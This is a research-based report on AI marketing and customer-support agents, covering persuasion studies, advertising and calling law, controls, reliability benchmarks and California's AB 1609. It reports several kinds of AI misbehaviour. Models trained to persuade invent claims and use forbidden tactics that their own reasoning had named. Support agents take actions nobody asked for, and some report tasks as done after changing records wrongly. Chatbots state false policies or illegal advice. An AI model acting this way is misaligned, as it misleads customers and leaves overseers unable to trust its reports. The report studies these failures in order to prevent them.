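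Other results in the paper make the effect more believable, though I trust its direction more than its size. When El and Zou described the simulated customers by traits such as age and income instead of a biography, the second version of the training raised Llama's misrepresentations from 2.44% to 3.58%, with an increase in every run. With the first version, Qwen's misrepresentations rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, while its sales barely changed. Real people preferred the trained Llama's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, so the gain in persuasion wasn't limited to simulated customers. Misrepresentations increased even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

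*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect in a setting where invented facts are easier to spot. Small Qwen models played the prosecutor in historical London criminal trials and were supposed to use only a fixed list of evidence. Their reward depended almost entirely on how far they moved the belief of a juror, played by another model. Against a sceptical juror, the number of invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six after 100 training steps. The tendency to invent claims carried over to a task the models had not trained on, persuading a buyer to view a house.

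Wei and colleagues also tested remedies. A prompt listing the permitted and forbidden tactics helped at first, but the effect faded as training went on. The models identified the forbidden tactics in their written reasoning and used them anyway. Penalising each forbidden tactic during training cut their use by more than half but made the models considerably less persuasive, and it worked better against coercion than against falsehood. Teaching the models to recognise invented claims barely changed their behaviour. One weakness of the study is that the same model played the juror and judged which tactics the prosecutor had used.

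*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta model that learned to write ads from past click rates. In a ten-week test with 34,849 US advertisers in 2024, it raised the click rate from about 3.1% to 3.3%, a relative gain of 6.7%, compared with a model that had learned to imitate good ads. The test measured clicks, views and the number of ads, but not whether the text became less accurate. Advertisers had to select each variant before it ran, a check that is lost when an agent selects its own variants.

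Training an agent to sell need not lead it to make false claims if the company also trains it for accuracy. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a trial on 100 websites with 14.8 million visitors. Visitors saw no agent, a sales agent called Javo or a general-purpose model with the same tools (some sites also had human staff). Javo's training included 34,000 examples of rules such as never stating anything absent from the catalogue. Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with no agent (95% confidence interval 5.1% to 14.9%). Auditors found unsupported claims in 0.15% of its replies, compared with 0.56% for the general-purpose model. Training on the rules only slightly lowered Javo's score on a sales benchmark, to 7.01 from 7.13 for a version trained without them.

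Tannenbaum runs the company that sells Javo, and nobody independent reviewed the statistics. Javo had 452,000 conversations, and at roughly four replies in each, even a 0.15% error rate comes to about 2,700 unsupported claims.

### What personalisation adds

There is only weak evidence that messages tailored with detailed customer records sell more, though marketers often expect them to and want to give agents those records. In the largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with 19 language models. Giving the model information about the person shifted opinions by an extra 0.43 percentage points on average, and no method of personalisation added more than one point. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with a basic instruction to persuade.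 But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, the same trade-off as in the sales experiments.

Political persuasion differs from shopping, but experiments with money and advertisements have also had mixed results. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) showed people charity appeals and let them donate from a ten-cent bonus. In the first experiment (658 people), appeals tailored to age, sex, politics and religion raised no more than generic ones. In the second (642 people), tailored appeals raised 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for generic ones (d = 0.12, where 0.2 counts as small). In both experiments, people rated AI appeals written for the wrong kind of person as less persuasive than generic ones. An agent that guesses its customers' traits will sometimes guess wrong, which may cancel much of the gain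 from tailoring.

Good general copy seems to matter more than tailoring ads to personality. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025), ads that a model had tailored to personality did about as well as human ones, winning 51.1% of choices among 400 people. AI ads that used general appeals, such as expert authority or scarcity, won 59.1% of choices among 800 people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and concluded that models can match human persuaders, though results depend heavily on the setting.

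*Sensed but Not Told* (2026), an overview, cites work in which messages matched to people's personality or values beat generic ones, and a study in which GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had demographic information about them. It also cites other large studies in which personalization added little over a strong generic prompt.

Live conversation has a larger effect. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were sponsored:

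- With a search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one.
- With a chatbot that merely listed them first, 26.8% did.
- With a chatbot told to promote them, 61.2% did.
- With a warning and a "Sponsored" label added to that chatbot, 55.5% still did, a difference too small to be statistically significant.

When the chatbot had instructions to hide its purpose, 40.7% of participants chose a sponsored book, and hardly anyone could identify what it had promoted. The stakes were low, and people who had used the persuasive chatbot were about as willing as the others to keep their book instead of taking a dollar. Still, a label alone is weak protection when the chatbot advising people is also selling to them.

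Leaving health, religion and politics out of customer records removes a serious legal risk for the deployer and probably reduces sales only slightly.

### Opt-outs, inferred illnesses and invented people

Companies ignored opt-outs before AI agents existed. In January 2024 the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, fined the meal-kit company HelloFresh £140,000 over 79 million emails and a million texts. Some people kept receiving them after asking the company to stop. That August the US camera maker Verkada agreed to pay $2.95 million after the Federal Trade Commission accused it of ignoring opt-outs and omitting unsubscribe links in a campaign of more than 30 million emails.

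Agents add new ways for a company to keep messaging people who have asked it to stop. A customer whose husband has just died may reply "please leave us alone" instead of clicking the unsubscribe link, and the agent may send condolences but keep her on the list. If she opts out of emails, the agent may switch to texts because the phone list has no record of her request.

An agent can also act on something a customer never disclosed, and as with the joined records in surveillance, a correct guess can do more harm than a wrong one. In 2022 the ICO fined the catalogue retailer Easylife £1.35 million, later reduced to £250,000, for inferring illnesses from the purchases of 145,400 people. If a customer bought a jar opener, for example, the company assumed they had arthritis and phoned to sell them glucosamine patches. Easylife needed a list of telltale products, but a language model can make such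 inferences from any purchase history without being asked.

Sellers have also had a reason to pass bots off as people. In a 2019 field experiment on loan renewals, which Tannenbaum cites, telling customers at the start that they were talking to a bot cut purchases by about 80%. Wired reported in 2024 that a calling bot from the company Bland AI would tell people it was human if its instructions said so. Javo introduced itself as an AI and still raised revenue, so disclosure may reduce sales less now than it did in 2019.

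Invented personas can also go unnoticed for months. In 2024 and 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on a Reddit debating forum, some while posing as a trauma counsellor or a rape victim. The forum's moderators found out only when the researchers told them. A marketing agent could use invented personas to praise a product.

In 2024 the FTC accused Rytr, an AI writing service, of providing a tool that turned a few words into a detailed customer review, and said that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews. The FTC banned Rytr from selling the tool but cancelled the order in December 2025, saying that the complaint had not shown a violation and that the order burdened AI innovation. Companies that publish invented reviews are still liable.

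### Prices and budgets that run away

In December 2025 an investigation by Consumer Reports and others found that Instacart, a grocery delivery company, had shown shoppers prices up to 23% apart for the same product in the same shop. Instacart said it had varied prices at random, without using personal data, and it soon stopped the tests. New York's attorney general nevertheless wrote to the company on 8 January 2026 to ask for details of its pricing practices, according to Duane Morris' *New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act Is in Effect* (2026). An agent that chooses who gets a 20% discount raises a similar concern, because customers pay different prices without knowing why.

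Pricing software can also set prices that no buyer would plausibly pay. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed a book about flies listed on Amazon for $23.7 million. One seller's program set its price at 0.998 times a rival's, and the rival's program set its own at 1.27 times the first seller's. Each round raised both prices by about 27%, and both programs were working as designed. Bids for advertisements can escalate in the same way. An agent told to keep sales steady raises its bid when a competitor outbids it, and the competitor's software may then raise its own.

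A fault in an advertising platform can have the same effect as a bad bid. On 23 April 2023, an error in Meta's advertising system spent many companies' daily budgets within hours, at several times the usual price. Many companies noticed late because it was a Sunday.

The research firm Adalytics reported in March 2025 that advertisers had paid to show ads to bots, including bots that openly identified themselves, even where the advertisers had bought bot filtering. If bots click more than people do, an agent that optimises for clicks will move its budget towards the bots. Completed sales, minus refunds, are a much safer measure.

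### The law on messages, calls and claims

| Law | Main duty for a marketing agent's deployer | Maximum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CAN-SPAM Act (US email) | Truthful sender and subject line, postal address, an opt-out that takes effect within 10 business days | $53,088 per email |
| Telephone Consumer Protection Act, TCPA (US calls and texts) | Consent before calls with an artificial voice; respect for do-not-call requests | $500 per violation, $1,500 if wilful |
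| FTC rule on reviews (US) | No fake reviews or testimonials, including those written by AI | $53,088 per knowing violation |
| ePrivacy rules and GDPR (EU) | Consent before marketing emails, texts and automated calls, with an exception for existing customers' emails | Under the GDPR, €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
| Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations (UK) | Largely the same as the EU rules | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
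| Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act (New York) | A notice beside prices set with personal data | $1,000 per violation |

In the United States, a company may email people who never asked to hear from it, as long as it stops when they object. Recipients generally can't sue under the CAN-SPAM Act, so enforcement falls mainly to the FTC, the states and internet providers. Calls are riskier for the company because the people called can sue, often as a class.

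In January 2024 a robocall used a cloned voice of President Biden to tell New Hampshire voters to stay at home. The next month the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, so a company needs consent before an AI agent calls someone. For marketing calls, FCC rules require written consent. In August 2024 the FCC proposed that callers also disclose their use of AI when they ask for consent and at the start of each call. Since April 2025 people have been able to withdraw consent in any reasonable way, and the company has 10 business days to comply.

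Courts have since reduced the FCC's power over this law. In January 2025 an appeals court struck down a rule that would have required separate consent for each seller. That June the Supreme Court held in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* that trial courts don't have to follow the FCC's reading of the statute. Some trial courts have then decided that people can't sue over unwanted texts under the do-not-call provisions. A court could also reject the FCC's view of AI voices, but deployers would be unwise to count on that, because a synthetic voice is so plainly artificial.

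Claims about products fall under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive practices whether or not the company meant to deceive. A company needs evidence for a factual claim before making it, even if its software wrote the claim. The FTC also pursues sellers of AI sales tools. In August 2025 it sued Air AI, which marketed software for automated sales calls, over promises about earnings and refunds. The agency said some customers had lost as much as $250,000.

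European rules generally require consent for marketing emails. The main exception lets a company email its own customers about similar products if it offers an opt-out both when it collects the address and in every message. Anyone can object to direct marketing at any time, and the company must then stop. The EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that data which indirectly reveal a sensitive trait get the same protection as data which state it directly, so a list of "probable arthritis sufferers" needs a special legal basis, usually explicit consent. Automated calls also need specific consent. In September 2025 the ICO fined two UK home energy companies a total of £550,000 for calls that used actors' recorded voices to pass as live staff.

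EU unfair-practices law bans fake reviews and misleading claims, and a separate consumer rule requires online sellers to tell buyers when a price has been personalised by automated decision-making. Since April 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of worldwide turnover for unfair practices without first going to court. General duties to tell customers that they are dealing with AI also apply.

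New York goes further than the EU on the wording of a pricing notice. According to Regulatory Oversight's *New York Begins Enforcing Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act* (2025), businesses have had to display "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA" since 10 November 2025. Bond, Schoeneck & King's *New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act Imposes New Disclosure Requirements on Businesses* (2026) says that only the attorney general can enforce the law, and must first give a company time to fix the problem.

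Proskauer's *Your Data, Your Price* (2026) lists exceptions, including many financial firms, ride fares based only on distance and time, and certain discounts for existing subscribers. The retailer's coat discounts fit none of these, so it should either show the notice or offer everyone the same price. Proskauer also reports that the attorney general questioned whether Instacart's disclosures were clear enough, which suggests that a line in the terms and conditions would not be enough. More such laws may follow, as Skadden's *New York Algorithmic Pricing Law Enacted as Other Jurisdictions Weigh Controls* (2026) noted bills on pricing algorithms in Tennessee and New Mexico.

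### 96 wrong messages a day

Suppose the invented retailer sends 48,000 messages a day and 0.2% go to people who have opted out:

48,000 × 0.002 = 96 possible violations a day

A marketing manager who sees that 99.8% of messages went to the right people might be pleased. The legal exposure depends on the channel.

| If the 96 messages are | Amount for each | Per day | Over 30 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
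| AI voice calls | $500 | $48,000 | $1.44 million |
| AI voice calls, wilful | $1,500 | $144,000 | $4.32 million |
| Emails, at the FTC's maximum | $53,088 | $5.1 million | $153 million |

The email figure is theoretical, since Verkada's settlement came to less than ten cents for each of its 30 million emails. The figures for calls are more realistic because the law sets the $500 and a class action can combine thousands of calls. Texts fall in between because, under the do-not-call provisions, a person can sue only after receiving more than one within 12 months, and then for up to $500 each. Some of the 96 may not be violations if the person opted out within the last 10 business days. But a company whose logs show the same error every day for a month will struggle to argue that the error wasn't wilful.

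### Controls for a marketing agent

The suppression list, which holds everyone the company must not contact, should be kept in the system that sends the messages. When the agent submits a message, that system checks the recipient against the list and blocks the message if there is a match, regardless of the agent's decision. The agent should be able to add names to the list but never remove them. An instruction in the prompt is not enough, because a model can break a rule it has been given, as the trial experiment showed.

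The list should cover people as well as addresses, so that an opt-out by email also stops texts and calls unless the customer asked for something narrower. When it is unclear whether a reply is an opt-out, the agent should add the sender to the list, because losing one potential sale is better than risking a lawsuit. To test the block, staff can put a few of their own addresses on the list and in the campaign's audience, then check that no messages arrive.

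A claim library serves a similar purpose for the text. Each entry holds an approved statement, the evidence for it, the name of the person responsible and an expiry date. For the coat, "waterproof" might link to a laboratory test, and "ends Sunday" to the sale's closing date. The agent may rephrase an approved statement, but a separate check blocks any factual claim that matches no entry. Tannenbaum used a filter of this kind, which compared prices, discounts and policies with each shop's data before a customer saw them. Rephrasing remains the weak point because it can turn "waterproof" into "keeps you dry in any storm", so someone should read a sample of the messages that pass the check.

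Caps limit the damage when other checks fail. The retailer might allow each customer to receive at most two marketing messages a week across all channels. It might restrict calls and texts to between 8 a.m. and 9 p.m. in the customer's local time, the hours that US rules allow for sales calls. It might also set a daily spending limit on the advertising account, a second limit on the payment card and a maximum rise of 20% a day in any bid. Someone other than the agent has to control these settings.

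Reviewers can't approve every message at this volume, but a day's 48,000 messages might contain only five new claims and two new audiences, which one person can check properly in half an hour. For each audience, the reviewer should see the selection rule in plain words and a few example customers. A rule such as "bought a coat more than three years ago" is fine, but "recently stopped buying wine and started buying loose dresses" is a guess that the customer is pregnant, even though it doesn't mention pregnancy.

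Complaints and opt-outs are the best early warning that something has gone wrong. Google tells bulk senders to keep the share of emails that Gmail users report as spam below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%. For the retailer, those limits would be 48 and 144 reports a day if every recipient used Gmail. Tannenbaum paused an agent on any website where complaints more than tripled or where more than 0.1% of conversations contained an unauthorised offer. Two of the 100 sites triggered a pause, both because of unauthorised discounts.

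The retailer should track these rates for each variant as well as for the whole campaign. If the subject line that brings in the most sales also brings in the most refunds, it probably misleads buyers about the coat. The retailer should also investigate a sudden fall in opt-outs, because the unsubscribe link may have stopped working.

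## Customer support agents, their errors and the right to reach a person

People can ignore a marketing message, but someone who contacts customer support usually has a problem that only that company can fix. If the AI agent handles it badly, the customer's only remedy is a person at the same company, if they can reach one. How much harm the agent can do in the meantime depends mainly on what the company allows it to do.

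### Answering, changing an account and moving money

A company can let a support agent answer questions, change customers' accounts or move money. The fictional telecom company's agent does all three, and the worst plausible error becomes more serious with each.

| Authority | Ordinary use | Worst plausible error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answering | Explains how to end a contract | Tells thousands of customers that they can leave without a fee, and the company has to honour it |
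| Changing an account | Moves a customer to a cheaper tariff | Cancels the wrong line, and the customer loses the number that her bank and her doctor use |
| Moving money | Refunds up to €50 | Misreads a new bill format and pays every customer with two lines who writes in |

An agent with more authority can also act on its own mistakes. In the 02:40 case, the agent misread the bill and, because it could move money, made a payment based on that error within seconds.

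Errors also differ in how easily the company can undo them. It can correct a wrong answer if it knows who received it, but a cancelled phone number may take days to restore. If the agent wrongly pays the full €50 in 400 cases a day, the company loses €20,000 a day, and few customers will send the money back.

This order has exceptions. A customer could die if the agent wrongly tells her that her medical alarm will work during a line fault, even though the agent has only answered a question.

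Agents sometimes use their authority to do things the customer didn't ask for. *𝜏-knowledge* (2026), a report from Sierra, which sells support agents, describes models that carry out the right steps and then add unnecessary ones, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer needed only a replacement card. Giving an agent more tools increases the number of unnecessary actions it could take.

### Companies answer for what their agents tell customers

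In November 2022 Jake Moffatt needed to fly to a grandmother's funeral. Air Canada's chatbot said customers could buy an ordinary ticket and claim the lower bereavement fare within 90 days, but the page it linked to said the airline did not give this discount after travel. Air Canada refused Moffatt's claim and later argued it was not liable for what its chatbot said.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (February 2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, rejected the airline's suggestion that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, calling it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal reasoned that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that customers had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. It ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, of which C$651 was damages.

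*Moffatt* became the standard citation for the rule that a company can't blame its software, although the decision doesn't bind other courts and companies were liable for what their staff and websites said long before chatbots existed. Moffatt, the customer, had a screenshot of the conversation. If a company doesn't store the exact text of each reply, the customer may have the only copy.

A wrong answer can also spread among customers much faster than a tribunal case proceeds. In April 2025 users of Cursor, a popular code editor, found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. An AI support agent that signed its emails "Sam" told one of them that a new policy allowed only one device per subscription, but no such policy existed. The user posted the reply on Reddit, and other customers said they were cancelling. Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell apologised, explained that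 a security change had probably caused the logouts, and said the company would label AI replies to support emails.

New York City's chatbot for business owners also only answered questions. In March 2024 the news site The Markup reported that it had told employers they could take a share of their workers' tips and landlords they could refuse tenants with housing vouchers, both of which are illegal. The city added stronger warnings but kept the chatbot online. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said he would shut it down.

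### Getting it right once and getting it right every time

These cases show what can go wrong but not how often. The best-known test of that is tau-bench, which Sierra released in 2024. A language model plays a customer who wants, for example, to change a flight. The agent has a written policy, a set of tools and a database of bookings. After the conversation, a program checks whether the database matches what correct handling would have produced, so an agent that replies politely but refunds the wrong order fails. Barres, one of the benchmark's developers, lists a second version from June 2025 and a third from March 2026 that added voice calls and a large collection of company documents.

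Tau-bench also introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all of *k* attempts at the same task. This matters to a company because many customers bring the same problem, and each of them needs it solved. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance of eight successes in a row is:

0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43, or 43%

However, attempts at the same task are rarely independent. Suppose one agent has a 90% chance of succeeding at every task, while another always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth. Both average 90% on a single attempt. If an agent must succeed on all eight attempts at a task, the first scores 43% and the second still scores 90%. The second agent is much easier to manage, because the company can find the tasks it fails and give them to people.

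Real agents fall somewhere in between. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites early results in which GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of retail tasks in a single attempt, but on 25% in eight out of eight attempts. Sierra's banking test is harder because each task draws on about 19 documents and needs nine or ten tool calls on average. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) reports on 507 business tasks, each run 20 times, covering shops, travel bookings, car insurance and internal staff support. The last column of the table shows what the result would have been if attempts were independent and every task had the same chance of success.

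| Test and model | One attempt | All attempts | All attempts, if independent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tau-bench retail, GPT-4o | 61% | 25% of 8 | 2% |
| Sierra's banking tasks, GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 20.6% of 4 | 2% |
| Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% of 20 | 0.03% |
| Li and colleagues, Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% of 20 | 0.001% |

(In the third column, "25% of 8" means that the agent succeeded on all eight attempts in 25% of cases.)

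Claude Opus 5 handled about 241 of the 507 tasks correctly on every attempt, while Kimi-K3 did so for about 89. On a single attempt, they were nine percentage points apart, so a company choosing between them by single-attempt scores would miss most of the difference.

Vendors can also quote a much more flattering number, the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in several attempts. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts, but only 11% in all 20. The higher figure means little for customer support because the researchers restored the database before each attempt, which a company can't do after its agent has cancelled the wrong booking.

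The designers chose demanding tasks, so these scores don't show how often an agent fails with ordinary customers. Sierra reports that leading models routinely pass 80% on the older airline, retail and telecom tasks. Scores also rise quickly. The best result on the banking tasks was 25.5% in March 2026, and GPT-5.5 reached 37.4% within months.

An agent's performance in one business is a poor guide to its performance in another. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 81% of attempts at retail tasks but only 50% of attempts at travel bookings. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 69% in retail and 8% in car insurance.

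The kind of failure matters as much as the rate. In Li and colleagues' tests, about 80% of failures, averaged across models, involved trouble with tools. For instance, an agent might fail to find a record and carry on as if it had found it. In another 10%, the agent changed records incorrectly, sometimes while reporting that the job was done. A customer told this would have no reason to complain until the error showed up, for example on the next bill.

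### Two years of progress in reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested whether better models are also more dependable. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each of 26 airline tasks from tau-bench and 165 general assistant tasks. For each task they calculated a consistency score:

consistency = (2*p* − 1)²

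Here *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the formula measures whether a company can predict the outcome, good or bad.

Consistency remained low. Overall reliability improved only slightly over the two years, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and almost none on the general ones. Agents coped well when the researchers deliberately made tools fail, but they were more sensitive to changes in wording. A customer who writes "end my plan" may therefore get a different result from one who writes "cancel my subscription".

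The newest models broke far fewer rules, but wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in every model. That supports treating an agent's authority to move money separately from its other permissions. However, the sample included only 26 airline tasks, and a language model judged which rules the agents had broken.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that how reliable an agent needs to be depends on whether a person checks its work. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten can still be useful to an employee who reviews what it does, but it is unacceptable if it deals with customers alone at night.

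A company can run this kind of test on its own cases. The telecom company might choose 50 past requests, including several from customers with two lines, and run each 20 times on a copy of its database. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting the minimum acceptable results before the runs, so that a team can't lower them after seeing the scores. Even if an agent succeeds in all 20 runs of a request, its true failure rate on that request could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. For refunds, the company should therefore pool results from many similar requests before trusting them.

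### When the policy is to blame

Some apparent errors come from the rules a company gives its agent. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, examined the airline and retail policies in the second version of the benchmark tau-bench. The airline policy forbids customers with the cheapest tickets from changing their flights, but lets them upgrade to a better cabin, where changes are allowed. The policy doesn't settle whether a customer may upgrade first and then change the flight. Some agents allowed this and others refused, but the benchmark counted only one of these responses as correct.

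Cao found such gaps behind 7 of the 50 airline tasks. Three models attempted every task four times:

| Model | Success on the 7 ambiguous tasks | Success on the other 43 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 32.1% | 64.5% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 42.9% | 48.3% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 35.7% | 40.7% |

The strongest model lost the most on the ambiguous tasks. If those tasks were simply harder, it should have lost the least. The benchmark's maintainers had also independently revised all seven ambiguous tasks. They revised 29 of the 50 tasks in total, so some overlap was likely, but Cao puts the probability of all seven being among them by chance at 1.6%.

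The retail policy had gaps too, but they affected none of the 114 retail tasks. Once an agent modified an order, the software changed the order's status and rejected any further modification, so no agent could act on the doubtful reading. Cao suggests that ambiguity causes harm only where tools don't enforce the rule. A comparison of two policies can't prove this, especially since the airline's rules were also more complicated.

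Benchmarks have other faults. An earlier audit found errors in 24 of the original 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the remaining 26. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen (2026) had two language models rate how well each airline task in the third version matched its expected outcome. The average ratings were 3.5 and 4.5 on a scale of 1 to 10. These scores probably exaggerate the problem, because the benchmark often records the final decision without the steps towards it.

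Rewriting its policy may be the cheapest improvement a company can make. If the telecom company's policy allows "one goodwill credit a year", an experienced employee knows whether that means a calendar year or twelve months, and whether a customer with two lines gets one credit or two. Without that knowledge, the agent may apply the rule differently each time. The company could settle both questions by adding one sentence to the policy, and enforce the rule with a check in its payment software.

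### What a low transfer rate can hide

Many companies judge a support agent by its transfer rate, the share of contacts it passes to a person. A low rate saves staff time, but it doesn't show that the agent solved the remaining cases. The table compares two invented agents, each with 1,000 contacts, and assumes that staff solve every case they receive.

| Outcome | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
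| Transfers to a person | 80 | 200 |
| Agent solves the problem | 620 | 720 |
| Customer has to contact the company again | 180 | 50 |
| Customer gives up | 120 | 30 |

Agent A's transfer rate is 8% and Agent B's is 20%, so Agent A looks better on a manager's dashboard. But Agent A leaves 300 customers without a solution, compared with 80 for Agent B. Brinsa's *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (2026) likewise warns in a heading that a customer who drops out of contact looks like a success.

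Customers seem to find many of these conversations useless. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Customer service chatbots* (2026), an analysis for California's legislature, cites research by the polling company Ipsos in which 35% of respondents said chatbots solve their problems effectively and 85% said they usually need a person. The answers mostly concern older chatbots that could not make changes to a customer's account, so they may understate what current agents achieve.

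Repeat contacts are a better measure than transfers. The company should count anyone who returns about the same problem within, say, seven days, including customers who switch from chat to phone. Reversals, which are agent actions that staff later undo, reveal wrong changes and payments, but only those that someone notices. Complaints come late and from few customers, but they include cases where the customer has lost patience with every other route. None of these measures counts customers who quietly give up, so the company also needs to ask a random sample of customers whether they got what they needed, and have staff review samples of conversations.

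China's market regulator recorded 56.3% more complaints about automated customer service in online shopping in 2024 than in 2023. More people were unhappy enough to complain to the authorities, but that doesn't mean the systems got worse, because companies were also using them for far more conversations. Judging whether they got worse would require the number of complaints per contact.

A company can compare its agent fairly with human staff by sending a random 5% of contacts straight to people, then comparing the rates of repeat contacts and complaints in that group with those in the rest. Comparing the cases the agent handles with those it transfers would be misleading, because the transferred cases are usually harder.

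### What happened after companies cut support staff

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, reported in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled two thirds of customer chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time staff. It also reported that repeat inquiries had fallen by 25% and that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much attention to cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person.

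Klarna kept the assistant, and in November 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 staff and had saved $60 million. The reports of both the success and the retreat come from Klarna itself, but they are compatible. The assistant took over most simple requests, and the company had underestimated how many people it needed to handle the other requests.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its cuts more completely. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 jobs, saying a voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The staff union replied that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. In August the bank apologised and told the 45 people they could stay.

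The largest reported success is at Salesforce, whose chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in September 2025 that AI agents had let the company reduce its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. Salesforce sells these agents, and headcount doesn't measure repeat contacts or complaints.

Job cuts in customer service because of AI are less common than the publicity suggests. In an October 2025 survey of 321 customer service leaders by the research firm Gartner, only 20% had reduced staff because of AI. A company that wants to make such cuts should probably leave posts unfilled when people resign instead of dismissing staff, because it can then stop cutting if more customers have to get in touch again about the same problem.

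### California's right to a human agent

On 28 September 2026 California's governor signed AB 1609, which requires large companies to give customers a way to reach a person instead of software. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that the requirement starts on 1 January 2027. According to the bill text reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), the law applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual US revenue and protects people whose account address is in California.

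The law forbids these companies to present a customer service chatbot as a human. If a reasonable person is likely to take it for one, the company must clearly disclose that it is not. Customers must also be able to ask for a person through ordinary words, a menu or a spoken request. The company must then make a good-faith effort to do one of two things:

- connect the customer to a person within 15 minutes
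- give the customer a specific appointment within one business day

After the connection, the company must try to keep any single wait under 15 minutes and the total under an hour. The 15-minute limit does not apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail. The duty to offer a person covers phone lines as well as chat, and a business can count as large whether or not it uses a chatbot.

Violations cost up to $5,000 for the first and up to $10,000 for each one after that. Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, so an ignored customer can't sue under it. A company meets the good-faith standard if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to comply. A company that plans its staffing sensibly but still falls short one afternoon is therefore probably safe, while one that hides the option to reach a person or never staffs it is not.

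The main gap is at night, because the duty applies only during regular business hours. The law describes these as including ten hours a day over a five-day week or eight hours a day over seven days, which is 50 or 56 of the week's 168 hours. For the other two thirds or so of the week, customers have no right to reach a person, and a continuous agent can be the only thing that answers.

The wording leaves some doubt about this because it defines regular business hours as those in which a company "customarily maintains customer-service functions", and a prosecutor could argue that an agent working all night is such a function. A cautious company would let the agent book appointments overnight, which costs little and satisfies either reading.

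The law exempts hospitals' communications about care and billing, credit reporting agencies, and phone services that comply with the state's service-quality rules. Much of the fictional telecom company's business would fall under the phone service exemption if it operated in California.

### What businesses objected to

The California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition against the bill. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the coalition argued that an early version of the bill would force online companies to set up phone lines, even for free services. The coalition also warned that strict time limits would rush staff into mistakes and weaken security checks.

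In response, legislators reduced the 15-minute requirement to a good-faith effort in April 2026. The final law does not require a company without phone support on 1 January 2027 to add it, provided that customers can promptly reach a person some other way. Legislators also dropped requirements that companies estimate the waiting time and let customers choose between text, email and phone.

The industry group InternetWorks still objected in June, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026). It argued that one rule can't suit a free app, a paid subscription and a marketplace, and that companies would replace useful AI tools with static help pages to avoid the cost. The complaint about free apps looks overstated, because the bill already excluded services with a free option and paid upgrades. The concern that time limits would rush staff is more reasonable,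 since those limits remained in the bill. The appointment option reduces that pressure only if the company has enough staff to keep the appointments.

The bill's sponsor, the Communications Workers of America, also had an interest, because the union was arguing for the jobs of support staff as well as for customers. What is good for one group isn't always good for the other, since a customer with a simple question may prefer an AI agent that answers in ten seconds.

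### New York City's proposal

Three weeks after California's law was signed, Mamdani's administration proposed a broader but less exact rule for New York City. In *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot ‘doom loops’ in New York*, Gold (2026) describes the rule's target as the "doom loop", in which a customer goes in circles without reaching anyone who can help. *NYC Proposes Rule Banning AI Chatbot Abuses* (2026), by the campaign group Protect Borrowers, says the proposal cites the group's research with Columbia Law School.

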